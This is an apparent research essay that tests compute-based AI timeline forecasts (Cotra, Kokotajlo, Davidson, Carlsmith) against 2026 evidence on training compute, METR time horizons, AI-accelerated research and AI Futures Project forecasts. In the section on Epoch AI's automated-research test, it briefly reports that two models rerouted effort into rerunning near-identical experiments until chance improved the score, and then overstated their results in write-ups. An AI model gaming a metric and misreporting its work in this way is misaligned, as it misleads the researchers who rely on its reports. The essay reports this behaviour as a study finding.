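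To model this, Davidson had to estimate how early AI becomes useful. He guessed that AI able to do all of the economy's cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of it, and thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated that research would go about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time AI could do 20% of that work. The speedup grows as AI takes over more tasks. In his central scenario, getting from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it.

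Davidson used the same requirements distribution as Cotra's report but got a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for her model. He was forecasting AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks, which is slightly different from transformative AI. The feedback from automated research accounts for only part of the ten-year difference. His model also allows for larger budgets, and for the possibility that running existing systems on huge amounts of compute makes up for some of their limitations.

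Surprisingly, if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a longer transition from 20% to 100% brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. When Davidson experimented with the model, shortening the transition by two years delayed full automation by three years.

Kokotajlo later applied an online version of this model to Carlsmith's probabilities. He guessed that Carlsmith would reach 50% at about +10, or 3 × 10^33 FLOP. With that as the training requirement, the model gave a date of 2033, and Kokotajlo concluded that Carlsmith's figures roughly implied even odds of a "singularity" by then. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the requirement in 2022 FLOP, while Carlsmith was thinking about 2020 techniques, but this hardly matters because two years of progress at Cotra's rate is less than a factor of two.

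The choice of model matters much more. At Cotra's fixed rates, +10 arrives between 2041 and 2045, so around ten years of the difference comes from Davidson's assumptions, not Carlsmith's opinions. Under Davidson's model, the probability climbs from Carlsmith's 20% in 2030 to 50% only three years later. That could happen if AI were already doing much of the research, but the model leaves out shortages of training data and the delay between developing a system and deploying it. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's probabilities but doubts that AI would speed up research so much could reasonably expect transformative AI in the early 2040s.

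### Cotra's later dates

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her own forecast about ten years closer.

| Transformative AI by | Cotra in 2020 | Cotra in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | not given | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | not given | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Her new median was the date Kokotajlo had calculated for someone who agreed with her about everything except the probability at 10^35 FLOP. She had moved partway toward his view of that probability, because she now thought training with short horizons was more likely to work, which lowers the compute required. Her median also changed because she had set a lower bar for what counts as transformative and because AI had improved faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* guesses that her dates are even earlier now.

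A commenter under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* calculated that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, Cotra's figures give it a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years. The commenter thought this was high, and that the chance dropped too suddenly afterwards. The forecast rises 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 but only ten in the following decade. Some slowdown makes sense if companies run out of room to increase spending, though nobody can be confident about when that will happen.

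Another commenter objected that all these dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Cotra's original report had set aside events that might halt normal research. A 20-year delay from regulation would matter more than most of the disagreements about compute.

### Which input moves the date most

The table shows when the world would reach four levels of effective compute under different assumptions. Each row changes one of Cotra's 2020 inputs and leaves out any feedback from AI-assisted research.

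| Assumption | +6 OOMs | +8 OOMs | +10 OOMs | +12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, with spending growing evenly until 2050 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2049 |
| All five orders of magnitude of spending by 2030 | 2028 | 2032 | 2041 | 2049 |
| Compute prices halve every 1.5 years | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
| Better algorithms halve requirements every 16 months | 2032 | 2036 | 2039 | 2043 |

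Early spending doesn't change the date for +12, because the same five orders of magnitude are in place by 2050 either way. But it brings the dates for +6 and +8 forward by seven or eight years, more than either of the other changes. A forecaster who expects spending to rise rapidly should therefore care a great deal about how much probability lies below +8, where Kokotajlo and Cotra disagree most.

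When the compute requirement is higher, the date depends more on inputs that compound for decades. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared Cotra's inputs with those of participants in a forecasting tournament, and found that disagreement about how quickly compute prices halve accounted for much of the difference in dates. The participants cited physical limits and rare materials as reasons for slower progress. Cotra considered her own price forecasts for after 2040 fairly unreliable.

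Algorithmic progress could move the date more than either of the other two inputs. Using Hernandez and Brown's figure without Cotra's adjustment brings the +12 date forward by six years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a threefold yearly improvement for the years since, which would have brought the date to 2036. Kokotajlo was right that the requirements distribution mattered more than hardware prices, but algorithms deserved at least as much attention.

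A small difference in probability matters most once spending has stopped growing, because each further order of magnitude then takes about four years at Cotra's rates. Her distribution gains roughly eight percentage points per order of magnitude between +9 and +12, so a disagreement of 20 points in that range can move a median date by 11 years. While spending is still rising quickly, the same number of orders of magnitude takes under four years. If all the growth in spending happens by 2030, it ends at a little over +7. A median requirement of +7 then gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, and a median requirement of +9 gives 2037.

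## Checking the reasoning against what has been built since 2020

No single training run has come near 10^35 FLOP. Measured in 2020 units, however, AI companies have covered about half of the twelve orders of magnitude, much sooner than Cotra expected. A system recognisably like Amp exists and does paid work, but economic growth still looks ordinary.

### Counting the orders of magnitude

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Compared with GPT-3:

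5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^23) ≈ 1,600

That is 3.2 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record had grown at that pace since GPT-3, it would now be around 10^28 FLOP. Either somebody has secretly done a much larger run, or single runs have grown more slowly than the trend.

Some of the strongest models used less training compute than the record. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the training that follows text prediction. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

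The rest comes from better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that rate from mid-2020 and gives every gain in orders of magnitude.

| Training run | More raw compute than GPT-3 | Better algorithms | Total |
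|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, released July 2025 | 3.2 | 2.3 (1.3 to 3.6) | 5.5 (4.5 to 6.8) |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 | 2.5 | 2.7 (1.5 to 4.3) | 5.2 (4.0 to 6.8) |
| A run the size of Grok 4 in late 2026 | 3.2 | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.7) | 6.1 (4.9 to 7.9) |

The last row comes to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 units, about four times the 10^29 that Kokotajlo offered as a threshold for enthusiasts. With Cotra's inputs, the world would have reached that level between 2028 and 2035, depending on how soon companies raised their budgets.

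The true uncertainty is wider than the ranges in the table. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their figure leaves out two large changes since 2024. Companies now train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let them work much longer on each question. Including both changes would raise the total. Some improvements also save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so no single multiplier is right for every size of run.

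Reaching 10^35 FLOP requires another 5.4 orders of magnitude. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If training runs grow at that rate and algorithms improve threefold a year, their combined effect reaches the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP in about 2033. If training runs return to growing fivefold a year, the date is 2031.

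### Amp without the evolution

Coding agents now call copies of themselves, search the web and keep their notes and goals in text files, much as Kokotajlo imagined. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments at AI companies. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

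They do this with about a hundred-millionth of the raw compute that Kokotajlo wanted for GPT-7 alone. Even the smaller model, sized to fit the world's supply of text, images and video, would need 7 × 10^30 FLOP, over ten thousand times as much as Grok 4. Kokotajlo seems to have been right that a language model calling itself could do useful work, but to have greatly overestimated the compute needed.

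Hardly anyone has built Amp's search over 50,000 generations of programs. Companies usually write the program around the model by hand, keep it fairly simple, and put their effort into training the model to use it. This makes sense, because training adjusts billions of parameters at once, while selection only reveals which programs did best.

A shortage of agents is unlikely to be the reason. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gave an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Kokotajlo's whole search comes to 2.5 billion program runs. Five years later, the main thing still missing is a good way to score Amp's programs, which is much harder to supply than agents. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has brought large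 gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

### Game players and design searches

OmegaStar remains almost untested, since the plan calls for 3 × 10^34 FLOP and the largest known training run of any kind used 5 × 10^26, less than a ten-millionth as much. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 simple games in a virtual playground called XLand, and they could play some games they had not seen in training, including versions of hide and seek. Its 2022 model, Gato, learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, which comes to roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twentieth of what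 AlphaStar used.

XLand supports Kokotajlo's hope that enough variety produces skills that carry over to new games. Neither project shows whether a far larger player would learn to do anything besides play games. DeepMind's later game player, SIMA 2, starts from the language model Gemini and then learns to act in three-dimensional games. OmegaStar would have trained on games first and read the internet only with leftover compute. Learning general knowledge from text turned out to take less compute, so developers had little reason to start with games.

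Skunkworks has a closer counterpart in DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Both have a language model write variations on a program, then test each one automatically and build on the best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

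The two systems also help answer nostalgebraist's question about what thousands of extra generations would add. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a fairly small model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands from much stronger models. A better model can evidently replace much blind search, which fits the view that GPT-7's quality mattered more to Amp than the number of generations.

But programs are even easier to test than antennas, because running a program shows exactly what it does. Nobody has an equally exact test for the rocket engines and nanomachines that Kokotajlo had in mind. There is less new evidence for the other two designs. The simulated worm and fly brains offer some support for Neuromorph, and nobody has attempted Crystal Nights at close to the intended scale.

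### Tasks that take a day

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. (This is not the horizon length in Cotra's formula, which concerns feedback during training.)

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon on its software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. In November, for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and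 colleagues (2026) tested public models again and included much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original tasks.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

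These results bear on whether long tasks require long-horizon training, one of the main disagreements about Kokotajlo's 80%. A 12-hour task is well within the range of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, whose median was 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Models trained with around 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP in 2020 units, below even the short-horizon median, now complete many such tasks. Companies don't publish how long training tasks run before the model gets feedback, so some of this ability may come from training on long tasks. Still, skills learned on short tasks seem to carry over to long ones rather well, at least in software. Kokotajlo's 10% chance that long horizons would block every route now seems high enough, and perhaps too high.

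Models do much worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that, in the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research was the easiest route from Kokotajlo's designs to a transformation, and the evidence on it has changed quickly. METR examined internal data and interviewed researchers at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

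Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the published version, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. The remaining evidence is mainly a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from every developer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model.

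A doubling may sound modest beside a trillionfold increase in compute, but researchers have to work much faster to bring it about. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. If algorithms speed up but the growth of training runs does not, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double progress in effective compute.
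2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally and the compute for experiments stays fixed, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra arrived at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She settled on roughly 10 times.

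The first step agrees with the count above. Better algorithms supplied about half of the six orders of magnitude since 2020, so they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. The second step is less certain, because squaring doubles any error on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which matches, but people's impressions of their own productivity are not very reliable.

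Direct tests have found smaller effects. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people each had a randomly assigned AI model and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps over having no AI, and it used only one task, which a computer can score.

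*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could do research alone. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

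These findings are compatible. A tool can save researchers most of their working hours without producing original ideas, and the two models in Epoch AI's test are older than the ones Anthropic was using in October. But the feedback loop still depends on people for original ideas.

AI has not yet caused a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which Cotra took to mean the world economy growing by 20% to 30% a year. No large economy is growing at anything like that rate, so AI is not yet transformative by the definition in the original question.

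### Why this is a poor test of the original claim

Kokotajlo's claim was about 10^35 FLOP and the ideas of 2020, whereas the systems of 2026 used about 10^26 FLOP and the ideas of 2026. Comparing them requires estimating how much compute the 2026 systems would have needed with 2020 ideas, and that estimate is uncertain by three orders of magnitude. The comparison also assumes that more compute could have replaced every later idea. This is reasonable for a method that only trains the same model with less compute, but less clear for reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which gave models abilities that the older training had not. Kokotajlo's imaginary researchers might well have discovered this method during their five years with fast computers, but no measurement can confirm that.

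Nor can disappointment at +6 refute a claim about +12. It can, however, count against the lower part of a distribution. Suppose that the world really has reached +6 and that this was not enough. Kokotajlo gave that outcome a probability of 60%, Carlsmith 75% and Cotra 90%. A reader who began by trusting Kokotajlo's distribution and Cotra's equally should now put 40% on his and 60% on hers. Removing everything up to +6 and rescaling the rest also lowers each forecaster's probability that +12 is enough:

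| Forecaster | Chance by +12, original | Chance by +12, if +6 was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, own view | 80% | 67% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 53% |
| Cotra | 50% | 44% |

This evidence is weak and may be premature. A model that could transform the economy would need time to do so, and companies have only just reached this level. Epoch AI's count could also be off by enough to put the world at +5.

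If AI transforms the economy early, somewhere between +6 and +8, that would be only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's requirements distribution over Cotra's, since his gave that range about 13% and hers about 10%. His dates would look far better than hers, but much of that advantage would come from his expectation that effective compute would grow quickly.

### From imagined designs to measured trends

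Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, and his forecasts no longer depend on OmegaStar or its companions. The group's AI Futures Model still assumes that a milestone requires some amount of effective compute, which the world reaches at some date. But the forecasters now estimate that requirement by taking something measurable that rises with capability, extrapolating it to the level they think the milestone demands, and finding the effective compute that corresponds to that level.

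The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally forecast when this would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that this method had serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards. In August they added two alternative methods, based on revenue and coding speedup.

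The revenue method extends the relationship between how capable models are and how much the leading AI company earns. For coding speedup they assume that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20:

log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings
4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The requirement is still a guess, but using 32, the figure the full model implies, moves the date by less than four months. The five-month doubling time is also a guess, and raising it to ten months would delay the date to early 2030. This improves on the argument about 10^35, where a different opinion about the requirement could move the date by decades. The weak point is now the data. Anthropic's staff surveys give a coding speedup of 4, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2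 in an earlier study and suspected that these figures were too low.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events before the scenario's final date and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

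Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on a well-known set of programming problems was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. The original graph of time horizons contained an error, and progress was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which of two published curves is used. The speedup in AI research was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level. They also guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that nobody had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025.

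There is no single correct way to combine such different measures. Averaging over categories gives 65%, averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The grading is still better evidence than the 2021 poll of readers, because events could have proved the forecasts wrong and in several cases did.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier throughout 2026. The first change, described in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came mostly from faster growth in time horizons and from how impressive Opus 4.6 was.

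| When forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Then METR published its findings about Anthropic. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define it as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their probabilities that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028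 range from 35% to 65%.

Several simple extrapolations support them, with dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. That result deserves some suspicion, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large so soon. Keeping only the matching histories selects the most explosive settings, and such a surprising speedup could equally mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. The forecasters discuss what the model may have got wrong, without reaching firm conclusions.

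The forecasts also depend heavily on one number. With METR's 1.4 for all developers in place of 2, and the same 80%, the speedup from AI is only 1.3. This is the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised by the higher figure. He argued that public models alone show little more than a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of faster progress in public data, on three of four measures, and traced it to reasoning models. This suggests that a new way of training was at least part of the cause, alongside any help from AI.

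The most detailed objection so far concerns what the benchmarks measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. For the length of task that the same models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027* had projected task lengths more than 100 times either company's figure. The best models of September should have managed 26.7 hours by the benchmark method, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

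A constant gap would only push the forecast dates back somewhat, since the trend would start lower but double just as fast. Making up a factor of 133 takes seven doublings, or a little over two years at METR's rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would suggest. Slower growth would undermine the extrapolations themselves, though four months is a short period from which to infer a trend. Critics also told him that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, in which case the internal figures would understate the models' abilities, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it is ahead, because it has published much less about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has.
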